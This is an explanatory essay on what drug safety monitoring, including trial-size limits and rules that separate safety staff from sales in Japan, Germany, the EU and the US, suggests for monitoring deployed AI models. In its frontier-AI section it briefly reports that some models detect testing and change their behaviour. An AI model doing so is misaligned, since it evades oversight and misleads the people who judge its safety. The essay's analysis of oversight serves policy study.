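# What the independence of drug safety monitoring teaches AI developers

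## What is drug safety monitoring, and why does it continue after approval?

Drug safety monitoring, or pharmacovigilance, is the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines, mostly after they go on sale. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, companies and government agencies study the reports, and sometimes a medicine gets a new warning or is taken off the market. Companies that build advanced AI systems face a similar problem because they also release products whose harms may appear only once millions of people use them. How much they can borrow from the drug industry depends on how its monitoring works, and especially on who does it.

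### From trial to pharmacy

A company first tests a promising compound in the laboratory and in animals. In the United States, it then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines, to begin clinical trials, which are tests in people. The average commercial application is about 14,000 pages long, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Natural History of a Drug* (2007), a chapter from a study of American drug safety. The company can begin the trials after 30 days unless the FDA objects.

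Trials come in phases, and FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, gives their usual sizes. Phase 1 tests the drug in 20 to 100 people over several months, mainly to find what dose the body tolerates. Phase 2 enrolls up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 tests whether the drug works in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years, and supplies most of the safety data. The Institute of Medicine estimates that about one in five drugs that enter Phase 1 reaches the market.

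The company then submits its results, and the regulator approves the drug if its benefits outweigh its risks for the disease it treats. For example, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) says a serious side effect might be acceptable in a cancer drug but not in a painkiller. In the European Union, the approval is called a marketing authorisation, and the company that holds it, the marketing authorisation holder, may sell the medicine and must monitor its safety.

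EU law requires the national regulators and the EMA, as well as the company, to run their own monitoring systems, as EMA's *Pharmacovigilance* explains. Bahri (2025), in *Pharmacovigilance*, tells patient groups that anyone can report a suspected side effect to a national regulator or to the company. An unsolicited report of this kind is called a spontaneous report. European reports go into a shared database, EudraVigilance, and a committee of regulators, scientists, clinicians and patient representatives assesses the concerns that emerge from it. FDA's *Step 5* describes the American counterpart, which has a reporting gateway called MedWatch and a newer system, Sentinel, that searches health records and insurance claims.

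People who monitor drug safety hope to catch signals early. A signal is information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm, strong enough to investigate but not proof of cause. If investigation supports the concern, the regulator can change the label or require further studies. In rare cases, it asks the company to withdraw the drug, according to FDA's *Understanding CDER's Postmarket Safety Surveillance Programs and Public Data*.

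### Why trials miss rare harms

All this would be less necessary if trials found everything. They can't, and the main reason is arithmetic.

Suppose a drug seriously harms one user in 1,000, and 3,000 people take it during trials. On average, three of them would be harmed, but there could easily be fewer by chance. Each participant has a 0.999 chance of avoiding the harm, so the chance that all 3,000 avoid it is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. Even if no cases appeared in the trials, researchers couldn't rule out a harm rate of about one in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level.

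The general version is the rule of three. If none of *n* participants has an event, the upper 95% bound on its true rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no events among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 participants the bound is one in 1,000, so a trial with no cases is compatible with as many as 1,000 cases if a million people later take the drug.

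Most medicines have fewer than 3,000 trial participants before approval. In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public files on 498 medicines that the EU approved between 2011 and 2023. The median number of people who had taken the drug before approval was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. By the rule of three, a harm that never appeared in those trials could still affect about one in 600 users of an ordinary medicine and one in 110 users of an orphan medicine. About half of all the medicines had been taken by fewer than 1,000 people. The yearly median fell from around 1,900 in 2011 and has mostly stayed below 900 since 2017.

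Bromfenac, a painkiller that American pharmacies sold for 11 months in 1997 and 1998, shows that trials before approval can miss rare harms. It caused serious and sometimes fatal liver damage in about one user in 20,000. The Institute of Medicine notes that the company would have needed 60,000 trial patients to detect this before approval, which is three times 20,000, as the rule of three predicts. Nobody routinely runs trials that big because they would take years longer, cost much more, and delay treatment for patients who might benefit.

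The rule also slightly overstates what a trial shows, because it assumes that investigators would have noticed the event had it occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper, advises readers to check how carefully investigators looked for an event before trusting a report of no cases. The upper bound can also be too high to be useful. In *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) give the example of a drug suspected of causing liver failure that 6,000 patients have each used for six months without a case. That makes 3,000 person-years, so the upper bound is one case per 1,000 person-years. But if liver failure ordinarily occurs once per 100,000 person-years, the drug could multiply the risk nearly a hundredfold and still fit the data.

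### Short trials and selected patients

Trials before approval can be too short as well as too small, and for some drugs the length matters more. The EU approved Picato, a gel for a skin condition called actinic keratosis, in 2012 after 1,165 people had used it in trials, none for more than three days. Bouwman and colleagues report that it was later found to be associated with a higher incidence of skin cancer, and it left the market in 2020. Trials with ten times as many participants, but the same three days of use and no longer follow-up, would probably not have revealed the risk.

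International guidelines recommend longer exposure when a drug is meant for long-term use against a disease that doesn't threaten life: at least 1,000 people in total, 300 of them for six months and 100 for a year. The guidelines give no calculation behind these thresholds. In the European sample, 54% of the ordinary medicines for chronic use demonstrably met the six-month standard, compared with one of the 101 orphan medicines. The true shares may be higher, because some files reported exposure in a form that the researchers couldn't convert. The Hospitalist reported that most pivotal trials behind US approvals follow patients for six months or less. Even when a trial runs for years, each person in it may take the drug for only a few months.

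Trials often exclude people who have other illnesses or take other medicines, and they generally exclude pregnant women. The elderly and the very sick are underrepresented. People in all these groups may take the drug once it is on sale. Doctors will also prescribe it for conditions that nobody studied. The Institute of Medicine cites an estimate that 21% of the 725 million American prescriptions written in 2001 were for such unapproved uses.

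### Thalidomide and the first reporting systems

Thalidomide, the most famous drug disaster of the twentieth century, was largely a failure of this last kind. Doctors prescribed the drug to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused limb deformities in their babies. In 1961 an Australian doctor, William McBride, wrote to *The Lancet* that about 1.5% of babies ordinarily had congenital malformations, but up to 20% of those whose mothers had taken the drug did. In Germany, Widukind Lenz raised the same suspicion. At a rate of 20%, a study of just 15 exposed pregnancies would very probably have included at least one affected baby. The obstacle was the lack of a system for gathering what doctors were seeing, rather than a shortage of cases. The warning therefore depended on individuals who happened to notice a pattern and write it up.

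Governments built such systems within a few years, according to *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* (Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues, 2018). The United States had largely escaped the disaster because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, doubted the drug's safety. In 1962 it tightened its law to require evidence of safety and efficacy before sale. Britain introduced the Yellow Card, a standard form for reporting suspected drug reactions, in 1964. European legislation followed in 1965, and in 1968 ten countries began pooling their reports through the World Health Organization. By 2019 that programme had 165 member countries, according to *WHODrug*, a history of the drug dictionary that grew out of it.

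### How often problems surface after approval

Thalidomide and bromfenac are extreme cases, so they tell us little about how often safety problems emerge after approval. The best-known count is *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), by Downing, Shah and colleagues, published in the medical journal *JAMA*. They followed all 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells or their products) that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010 until February 2017, a median of 11.7 years. They defined a "safety event" as a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on an American label), or an FDA safety communication.

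Of the 222 products, 71 had at least one event, or 32%. The first came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

That figure means that for about a third of new drugs, the regulator later learned something serious enough to tell doctors about, not that a third of new drugs turned out to be dangerous. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, and the rest were split almost evenly between boxed warnings and safety communications. Drug Discovery Trends' *One in three drugs found to pose safety risks post FDA approval* identifies the three withdrawn drugs as Bextra (for arthritis), Zelnorm (for irritable bowel syndrome) and Raptiva (for psoriasis). The study also counts official actions, not harms, so a drug that nobody studied closely after approval could appear safe.

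Event rates were about 2.2 times as high for drugs with accelerated approval as for drugs without it. Accelerated approval is a faster route that can rest on indirect measures of benefit. Rates were also 1.9 times as high for drugs that the FDA approved close to its review deadline as for other drugs. Haste may explain the second result, but those reviews may also have run to the deadline because the evidence was hard to judge.

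*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, or 69%. This is much higher than the share Downing and colleagues found, mostly because the newer study included ordinary additions to the label's warnings section. At most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23%, had any of the three kinds of event that Downing and colleagues counted.

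Only one of the 42 withdrawn medicines in Bouwman and colleagues' European sample was withdrawn for a stated safety reason. They conclude that the plans for monitoring risks after approval must have been adequate, but this seems premature. Monitoring that missed risks would also lead to few safety withdrawals, and the other 41 withdrawals are classed as "commercial" based on the stated reason.

### The company holds much of the evidence

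Much therefore depends on how well drugs are monitored after approval, and the company selling a drug is responsible for a large part of that work. This creates a conflict of interest throughout the field, because the company that profits from a drug also holds much of the evidence against it.

Drug safety monitoring starts before approval. The companies or institutions that sponsor a trial write the study plan, pay for the study and oversee it. They also choose which questions to ask, within regulators' requirements. The Institute of Medicine observes that sponsors usually don't compare their drug with a rival unless they expect their own to do well. After approval, the company receives reports directly from doctors and patients, and its own staff assess them, even though a new warning can reduce sales.

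Drug safety involves many judgement calls, such as whether a patient's heart attack was caused by the drug or by age and diabetes, and whether four similar cases are a pattern. People whose employer would prefer one answer may drift towards it without hiding anything. But companies also have reasons to find harms early, such as avoiding lawsuits and keeping doctors' trust, and they know their products better than anyone. Hammad and colleagues, whose guide explains why the absence of cases proves little, work for the drug companies Takeda and Bristol Myers Squibb. Taking the work away from companies would mean losing some of that knowledge, and some countries' laws instead keep safety staff separate from the sales department.

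### Frontier AI models

The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) describes general-purpose AI systems as able to do many different tasks, such as writing, coding or generating images. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable of these systems. It tests a new model, then releases it, usually through an app or by selling other businesses access, and sometimes by publishing the model's files for anyone to run. There is generally no equivalent of the marketing authorisation for drugs, so the developer decides when the model is ready.

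The arithmetic of rare harms also applies to language models, with larger numbers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the frontier developer Anthropic, points out that safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. If 1,000 test queries produce no dangerous answer, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers at three in 1,000. At that rate, a billion queries would produce three million dangerous answers. Testers usually write nastier queries than ordinary users do, so the real number should be much lower, but the test alone can't show how much lower.

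Jones and colleagues try to close the gap by forecasting risk. They estimate the probability that each test query draws out a bad answer, even when most attempts fail, and extrapolate from the riskiest queries to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten. This method is useful, and drug trials have no obvious counterpart to it. But it has worked for increases of up to a thousandfold, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. It also assumes that test queries resemble real ones, the same problem that drug trials have with selected patients.

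That assumption is weak. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note that a model can respond differently to the same input and that controlled tests leave out the variety of real use. Some models also detect when someone is testing them. The official release for the expert assessment *International AI Safety Report 2026*, carried by AAP, warns that such models can then change their behaviour. Drug regulators have never had to deal with this, because a tablet's chemistry is the same inside and outside a trial.

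This is the case for post-deployment monitoring, which means collecting and assessing evidence about an AI model's use, behaviour and harms after release. Such monitoring involves the same conflict of interest as in the drug industry. Developers often keep control of key information about their systems, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of the same assessment. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of what users asked and what the model answered, but outsiders see little of this unless the developer shares it. If a developer publishes the model's files instead, other people can run it on their own machines, and there may be no central record.

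## What does the law keep drug safety staff separate from?

The rules in Japan and Germany keep drug safety staff separate from the people who sell the medicine, not from the researchers who developed it, although researchers can become attached to their own product. The European Union lets companies decide where in the organization to place their safety staff, but bars people from auditing work they are responsible for. The main American reporting rule covers what companies must report and doesn't assign the work to any department.

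As written, none of these rules stops a company from putting its safety staff and researchers under the same boss. In Japan, the government even tells the two groups to work together.

### Japan

Japan has the most explicit rule. Article 4 of the Japanese health ministry's *Ministerial Ordinance on Standards for Post-Marketing Safety Management* (2004), as amended up to 2015, requires every company that sells prescription medicines to have a safety division with enough capable staff. The division must be independent of the sales department and of any other department likely to hinder its work. This is structural independence, which means placing a function outside the departments whose interests could bias its judgement. The head of the division, the safety manager, must have at least three years' experience in safety or similar work and can't belong to the sales department.

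The ministry explained the rule to prefectural governors on 12 August 2014, in a notice titled *Enforcement of the Ordinance on Post-Marketing Safety Management*. It wanted safety staff to examine evidence and plan their response on purely scientific grounds, with as little influence as possible from commercial considerations such as profitability. It gave the departments that handle mergers and those that deal with the company's shares and bonds as examples of other departments that could interfere. Someone negotiating a merger, for instance, might prefer bad news about a drug to arrive after the deal closes. The ministry also ruled that three years as a sales representative don't, on their own, count as relevant experience for a safety manager, but three years spent mainly on managing studies of marketed drugs do.

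Research and development isn't among the examples. The phrase "any other department likely to hinder its work" is broad enough that an inspector could perhaps apply it to a development department that kept pressing for favourable conclusions. But under the same notice, the safety division is to cooperate with the development department when writing a risk management plan, which lists a drug's main safety questions, the studies that will address them, and the steps the company will take to reduce the risks. The ministry reasons that a company has to weigh a drug's benefits and risks from the development stage onwards, so the plan has to draw on what the developers learned. They know which side effects turned up in trials and which patients the trials left out. Strictly separating the two departments would deprive safety staff of this information.

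Gifu Prefecture's *Organisation Chart for Post-Marketing Safety Management*, a model for companies' paperwork, shows how an imaginary company might arrange this. The safety manager runs a medical information department, which contains the safety sections and a customer helpline. Clinical development belongs to a separate research headquarters but has an official role in collecting and examining safety information. The sales branches in Sapporo, Osaka and Fukuoka have an official role in collecting and providing information, but not in examining it. Companies can organise themselves differently, but the prefecture's example fits the ministry's reasoning well.

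Salespeople have a part in drug safety because they are the ones who visit doctors. The ordinance defines a medical representative as someone whose main job is to gather and supply safety information, through visits to health professionals and by other means. The Tokyo Metropolitan Institute of Public Health's *Post-Marketing Safety Management, Overview 2*, a training text, gives the sales department and the customer helpline as examples of units outside the safety division that can do this work. Companies can also pay contractors to collect reports, run statistical analyses and carry out recalls, but they can't outsource deciding what a report means or drafting the response.

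So the Japanese rule protects the judging of evidence much more than the gathering of it. A representative who wants a doctor to keep prescribing a drug has a reason not to ask about side effects. The ordinance requires the people who collect information to record it and send it to the safety manager in writing, which makes existing reports harder to suppress but does little to make representatives ask.

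#### Who decides

The safety manager also doesn't normally make the final decision. Under Articles 8 and 9 of the ordinance, the manager examines incoming information without delay and drafts any measures that seem necessary, such as a new warning on the label, a recall or a halt to sales. The general marketing supervisor, who has overall responsibility for the quality and safety of what the company sells, then evaluates the draft and decides. A company can let the safety manager decide instead, but only for kinds of measures it has specified beforehand in its written procedures.

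The supervisor must respect the safety manager's opinion, but the ordinance sets no separate independence test for the supervisor, who is a company director in Gifu's chart. The ministry wanted to keep profit concerns out of the safety division, and a director has to think about profits. The separation therefore protects the safety manager's advice from those concerns better than it protects the supervisor's decision.

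Written records partly make up for this. The safety manager has to submit each draft in writing and keep a copy, and the supervisor has to record the decision, so there should be two documents showing that a supervisor rejected a proposed recall. The company must generally keep them for five years after it stops using them, for example after the product's approval ends, according to the ministry. For some medicines made from biological material, the period is 10 or 30 years. An executive who overrules the safety division therefore knows that an inspector may later read about it.

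#### Lower-risk products and quality control

The separation from sales also applies beyond prescription drugs. Companies that sell only non-prescription medicines don't need a central safety division, but their safety manager still can't belong to the sales department, and the unit that does the safety work must be independent of that department. Under Article 15 of the ordinance, the same goes for companies that sell cosmetics. Not requiring a division seems sensible, since a company with a few mild products may not have enough safety work to fill one.

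Japan has a parallel rule for quality assurance, the staff who make sure that each batch of a medicine is what it should be. Kyoto Prefecture's *GQP Case Collection*, a set of questions and answers on that rule, says the quality assurance division must also be independent of sales, and cites the same concern about profitability. Japanese regulators evidently see commercial pressure as a general problem for anyone whose job is to find fault with a product.

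#### The 2025 amendment

In May 2025 Japan's parliament amended the main medicines law, the Act on Securing Quality, Efficacy and Safety of Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices, to add the post of safety manager, which had previously existed only in the ordinance. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune identifies the new provision as Article 17(6), which also covers the duty to prepare a risk management plan. The post should now be harder to abolish, because a ministry can change its own ordinance but only parliament can change an Act.

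The amendment also lets the authorities order a company to replace the officers responsible for its compliance with medicines law. They can do so when it is particularly necessary to prevent harm to public health from occurring or spreading, for example after an officer has broken the law. According to Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, the power is meant for officers who fail to correct illegal situations or who lead illegal acts. The authorities can also order a company to replace its safety managers and quality assurance managers.

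This could help safety staff, because the government can now remove an executive who ignores their objections and keeps breaking the rules. But it also gives safety staff one more way to lose their jobs, and it doesn't stop a company from dismissing a safety manager whose warnings are inconvenient. Preventing that would take quite a different rule, such as one requiring the regulator's consent before a company dismisses its safety manager.

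The ministry's *Promulgation of the Act Amending the PMD Act* (2025) gives the background as drug shortages following cases of misconduct, along with changes in the conditions for developing new drugs, so protecting safety staff from commercial pressure wasn't Parliament's main aim. The ministry's *Outline of the Act Amending the PMD Act* lists three changes under quality and safety, none of which separates safety staff from research: the two statutory manager posts, the mandatory plans for collecting information on side effects, and the replacement orders.

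The changes are taking effect in stages. The ministry's *Outline of the Order Setting the Commencement Date* (2025) set 20 November 2025 for the first provisions and 1 May 2026 for a second group. The law firm newsletter *Overview of the 2025 PMD Act Amendment* (Kasai and Kinoshita, 2025) gives May 2027 as the deadline for the quality and safety changes, so the safety manager's new status may not be in force yet.

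### Germany

German law gives independence to a person rather than a division. A company that puts finished medicines on the German market must appoint a graduated plan officer, or *Stufenplanbeauftragter*, who runs its safety monitoring system, collects and assesses reports of risks, and coordinates the response. According to *Graduated plan officer*, a guide from the federal drug regulator BfArM, the same person can also serve as the qualified person for pharmacovigilance (QPPV), whom EU law makes responsible for a company's drug safety system. The German role has extra duties, such as keeping systematic records of complaints and telling the local authority about defects that could lead to a recall.

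The rule on independence is section 19(6) of the AMWHV, the German ordinance on the manufacture of medicines. According to *Stellenbeschreibung Stufenplanbeauftragter* (2013), a model job description from the industry association BAH, the rule is that the officer *soll* ("should") be independent of the sales and distribution units. German drafters generally use *soll* for a duty that allows exceptions in unusual cases, and *muss* ("must") for one that doesn't, so calling independence an absolute requirement slightly overstates the rule.

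In practice there may be little difference. *Merkblatt Stufenplanbeauftragte/r gemäß § 63a AMG*, a 2024 leaflet from the health authority of the state of Hesse (Hessisches Landesamt für Gesundheit und Pflege), lists independence from sales and distribution among the basic conditions every officer must meet. The company must declare that its officer meets them and supply evidence, such as an organisation chart.

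An organisation chart is fairly weak evidence of independence, though. It can show that the officer doesn't report to the head of sales, but not whether the officer's bonus depends on the company's revenue, or whether colleagues who raised concerns were promoted. The Hesse authority also allows companies to appoint an officer they don't employ, including someone who works for a service provider, if they submit the contract or confirm its contents. Such an officer is well removed from the sales department, but may still want the company to renew the contract.

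Budgets can also limit what the officer does. In BAH's model, written for a fictional company, the officer reports directly to senior management and can take any decision the job requires, but needs a managing director's consent before exceeding the budget. This is a normal way to run a company, but the measures a safety officer most needs to be able to order, such as a large recall, may well be the ones that exceed the budget. Under this model, the officer would be independent of sales but would still need commercial approval for expensive decisions.

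The German rule doesn't mention research, and in the model job description the officer shares work with clinical researchers. The clinical trial rules of the time, since replaced, required every suspected serious and unexpected side effect in a trial to be reported within 15 days. BAH had the head of clinical research tell the ethics committees and the doctors running the trial, while the graduated plan officer told the authorities. For deaths and life-threatening reactions, both had seven days to pass on the key information and another eight to complete it. The two would have had to work from the same case details and, ideally, agree on how to interpret them. The association evidently saw no conflict between this arrangement and the officer's independence.

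Neither the Hesse leaflet nor the model job description gives a reason for the separation from sales. Their drafters presumably had the same worry as the Japanese ministry, since they named the same department.

Germany does have one safeguard relevant to dismissal. A company must notify the authorities before it changes its graduated plan officer, or immediately afterwards if the change was unforeseen, and the Hesse authority warns that failing to do so can be an administrative offence. The regulator can't necessarily block the change, but a company that replaced three officers in two years would have to report each change, and the regulator might ask why.

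### The European Union

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* (2012) sets out the detailed rules for the whole EU. Article 10 requires companies to have enough qualified safety staff, define managers' duties in job descriptions, and show who reports to whom in an organisation chart. Companies must also give the QPPV "sufficient authority" to influence the safety system. But the regulation doesn't require companies to have a separate safety department or to keep safety staff apart from sales or research. A company could put its safety staff in its research department and comply. It could also put them in its sales department without breaking any express ban in the regulation, but it might then struggle to convince an inspector that the QPPV had enough authority. A company that sold medicines in Germany would also have to satisfy the German rule.

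The regulation does require independence in one area, auditing. Companies must regularly audit their safety systems to check that the systems work and comply with the rules. The auditors can be company employees, but under Article 13 they must have "no direct involvement in or responsibility for the matters or processes being audited". A safety team member who enters case reports into the database can't audit how the team enters them, but a colleague from elsewhere in the company can.

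Japan is less strict about this. The 2004 ordinance requires companies to inspect their own safety work periodically, and the ministry's notice allows the inspector to be the safety manager, who runs the safety division. Japan's rules guard against pressure from the sales department and the EU's against people auditing their own work, so neither can replace the other. Suppose a company's safety staff repeatedly decide that reports of liver damage aren't worth pursuing. The Japanese rule should help to prevent this if the sales director is pressuring them. It won't help if they are acting out of habit or carelessness, which an outside auditor has a better chance of noticing.

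The auditor rule also has limits. An audit checks a system after the fact, so it may not catch a single bad judgement in time to matter to patients. The regulation also sends the audit report to the managers responsible for what the auditors examined. Those managers have to fix the problems, but they also have the most reason to play the findings down. To counter this, companies must document the dates and results of their audits and, where necessary, do a follow-up audit of any deficiencies. They must also keep records that let someone trace how and when they decided on each safety concern.

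The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) revised these rules, and most of it has applied since 12 February 2026. It left Article 10 unchanged and kept the requirement for independent auditors. A company's audits must now together cover all its safety activities over a defined period. The company must also audit any contractor that does safety work for it, even if their contract doesn't mention audits yet, and contractors need its written consent to subcontract that work. Companies often hire outside firms for safety work, so audits limited to the company itself would miss much of it.

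In the revised text, the Commission also treats part of drug development as safety work, which undermines the idea that EU law separates the two. Companies must list the sites where they carry out safety activities, and the 2025 regulation's list of those activities includes managing studies both before and after a drug's approval.

These rules could change again, because the EU has been rewriting its basic medicines legislation. In April 2024 the European Parliament (2024) adopted its position on a new regulation that would repeal Regulation 726/2004, one of the two laws that the detailed safety rules implement. The detailed rules would then need a new legal basis, which would give the Commission an opportunity to revisit them, though repeal wouldn't by itself create a duty to separate safety from research.

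### The United States

The main American rule on monitoring approved drugs is 21 CFR 314.80. It requires companies to promptly review reports of harm from any source, have written procedures for collecting, evaluating and reporting them, and tell the FDA about serious and unexpected cases within 15 days. It doesn't specify which department should do this or require the staff to be independent of sales or research. A company could comply with it even if its safety staff reported to a sales executive, although other rules or the company's own policies might prohibit that.

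This approach regulates a company's safety reporting instead of how it organises its staff. An inspector can check whether reports arrived on time more easily than whether anyone influenced the safety staff. But a company can send every report on time and still be slow to recognise what the reports mean together, and the Japanese ministry wanted to protect that kind of judgement.

The table sets out who must be independent of whom under each rule.

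| Jurisdiction | Who must be independent | Independent of what | Rule | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, prescription medicines | The safety division and its manager | Sales, and other departments likely to hinder safety work, such as those handling shares or mergers | Article 4 of the 2004 ordinance | To keep profitability out of scientific judgement, according to the ministry's notice |
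| Japan, non-prescription medicines and cosmetics | The safety manager and the unit doing the safety work | Sales, and other departments likely to hinder safety work | Articles 13 and 15 of the 2004 ordinance | The same |
| Germany | The graduated plan officer | Sales and distribution units | Section 19(6) of the AMWHV | None in the Hesse authority's leaflet or BAH's model |
| European Union | Auditors of the safety system | The matters and processes they audit | Article 13 of Regulation 520/2012, as amended in 2025 | None specific to independence; the audits test whether the system complies and works |
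| United States | Nobody, under this rule | Not applicable | 21 CFR 314.80 | Not applicable |

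## What power does the qualified person for drug safety have?

The EU lets companies decide where to put their safety staff, so much of its system depends on one person, the QPPV. The QPPV is supposed to see nearly everything a company knows about the safety of its medicines, and can take that information to regulators. But EU law doesn't give the QPPV the power to block a launch or withdraw a medicine.

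### One named person

Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on medicines for human use, requires a company that sells medicines to have a qualified person for drug safety (QPPV) "permanently and continuously at its disposal". The QPPV sets up and maintains the company's safety system. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* explains the role in its first module, released as a draft in February 2012. The agency writes "shall" for legal duties and "should" for advice on how to comply, and it uses "should" for most of the QPPV's specific powers.

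The QPPV must be an individual, not a firm, and must live and work in the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Each safety system has only one, so it should be clear who is responsible. The company gives the QPPV's name and contact details to regulators, who should be able to reach the QPPV or a briefed stand-in at any hour.

Britain kept the role after leaving the EU. Its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), lets the QPPV for UK products live in the UK, the EU or the EU's partner countries. According to MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance requirements*, a company whose QPPV lives abroad must also name someone in the UK who can see the side effect reports and help answer the regulator's questions.

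The rules on qualifications are fairly loose. The European Commission's 2012 regulation requires the company to make sure that the QPPV has adequate theoretical and practical knowledge, but it sets no minimum experience, whereas Japan asks for three years. A QPPV who isn't medically trained must have help from someone who is, and the company must document that help. EMA expects the company to check candidates' degrees and experience before appointing them. The company therefore judges the competence of someone who may later have to tell it that its best-selling drug is dangerous.

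Much of the QPPV's work centres on the pharmacovigilance system master file, a document that describes how the company monitors safety. It lists the sites where staff collect and evaluate reports, the databases they use, the contractors, and the audits. The European Commission requires companies to give the QPPV permanent access to the file and keep it ready for inspectors at all times. The file must include the QPPV's CV, the arrangements for absences, the tasks the QPPV has delegated, and a description of responsibilities that shows the QPPV has enough authority. If the company replaces its QPPV, it must tell EMA immediately.

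The EU published new medicines legislation in December 2026 that will change the directive behind these rules. The legislation enters into force on 23 December, according to RAPS's *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). It includes a directive that repeals Directive 2001/83/EC, according to *EU Pharma Package*, an industry news report. The European Medicines Agency's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* describes a transition period until 2028, so companies will have some time to adapt.

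### "Sufficient authority to influence"

Article 10 of the 2012 regulation requires that the qualified person have "sufficient authority to influence the performance of the quality system and the pharmacovigilance activities". This power is limited, because someone can influence a decision and still be overruled. It also applies to the monitoring system, including procedures, training and databases, and not to the medicines themselves.

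EMA makes the same distinction in its guideline. The QPPV should be able to change the system, but should only "provide input" into plans for managing a drug's risks and into regulatory action, such as an urgent restriction on a drug's use. Suppose a QPPV notices that staff record liver damage under five different names, which hides how common it is. The QPPV can change the recording procedure, but if the corrected figures then suggest that the company should stop selling the drug, the QPPV can only recommend doing so.

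The regulation doesn't define "sufficient" either. Its closest equivalent to a test is the requirement that the master file describe enough authority to "promote, maintain and improve compliance". The company writes that description itself, so it is weak evidence of the QPPV's actual authority. An inspector would learn more from a case where the QPPV and senior managers disagreed. The company's records of its safety decisions might reveal such a case, but the regulation doesn't specifically require them to include the QPPV's opinion.

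### What the QPPV can see, sign and report

The QPPV's access to information is much broader than their authority to act on it. EMA tells companies to make sure the QPPV receives all relevant information and can get anything else the QPPV considers relevant. This includes new safety concerns, finished and ongoing clinical trials, and information from business partners. The QPPV should also be able to get information from the database of side effect reports at any time, even if a database specialist has to be on call at night.

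Including ongoing trials is important because it lets the QPPV see into research and development. A side effect that appears when an old drug is tested for a new disease may also affect people already taking the drug.

EMA also wants the QPPV to be told early about plans to buy another company or its products. The buyer takes over responsibility for those products' safety, and may find that the seller kept poor records. The QPPV should see the contract's safety terms and be able to request changes. This is one of the few places where the guideline involves the QPPV in a commercial decision before the company has made it.

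EMA says the QPPV should be "involved in the review and sign-off" of plans for safety studies done after a drug is approved, which leaves open whether a study could go ahead without the QPPV's signature. The QPPV should also be able to trigger an audit of the safety system and should receive the plan for fixing any problems the auditors find.

The QPPV's strongest power is probably the right to talk to regulators. The QPPV is their contact person and must make sure they get complete data and prompt answers. EMA also makes the QPPV responsible for giving regulators any other information relevant to a medicine's benefits and risks, so the QPPV doesn't have to wait to be asked. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Ensuring medicines safety and managing risk as a Qualified Person for Pharmacovigilance*, a working QPPV describes notifying regulators of urgent problems. EMA's safety committee can then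 recommend anything from no action to withdrawal, though the QPPV says withdrawals are rare.

A QPPV can therefore start a process that ends with a drug leaving the market, although other people make the decision. Executives know this, which probably gives the QPPV more influence inside the company than the wording of Article 10 suggests. The QPPV also talks to the regulator every week, which makes it hard for the company to hide a problem the QPPV has raised.

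But the QPPV still works for the company, and the guideline doesn't bar the company from dismissing a QPPV whose reports are unwelcome. As in Germany, the authorities would at least hear about a replacement, and the EU's general whistleblower law may offer some protection. Still, a QPPV who wants to keep the job has a reason to be selective about which disagreements to press.

### Two roles with different powers

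#### The qualified person for manufacturing

EU law has another "qualified person", who does have stop authority, meaning the power to prevent or halt a release without the agreement of the people who want it. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a qualified person at the manufacturer must certify that each batch of a medicine was made and tested according to the law and the terms of its approval. The company can't lawfully release the batch without this certificate, which goes into a register that inspectors can see.

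This power is strong but narrow. The qualified person checks whether a batch matches its specification, but doesn't judge whether the medicine should be on sale. A batch that matched its specification would pass even if the drug caused liver failure in one patient in 20,000.

The narrowness also makes the power easier to grant. A batch usually either meets its specification or doesn't, and holding one back for a week rarely does much damage. Deciding whether to withdraw a medicine means weighing uncertain harms against benefits for everyone who takes it, and some patients may have no good alternative. A QPPV with that power could hurt people by using it too readily, as well as by not using it. This is a good reason to leave the final decision to regulators, but a weaker reason to deny the QPPV a more modest power, such as delaying a product's launch for a few days while regulators look at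 new evidence.

#### Japan's safety manager

Japan's safety manager has no stop authority either, but does have a formal way to disagree. Under Article 6 of the health ministry's 2004 ordinance, the manager drafts safety measures and must also give the general marketing supervisor a written opinion on the company's safety work whenever the manager thinks it necessary. The manager must keep a copy. The manager could write, for instance, that the company has too few people to read incoming reports, without having to propose a recall or a new warning.

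The ordinance requires the supervisor to "respect" these opinions but doesn't define the word. A reasonable reading is that the supervisor has to take an opinion seriously and have a good reason for rejecting it. The word can't mean "obey", because the supervisor makes the decision.

The safety manager normally keeps the file too, so an executive who wanted an awkward opinion to disappear would have to get it from the person who wrote it. This protection has a gap, because Article 16 lets a company name someone else in its procedures to keep the records.

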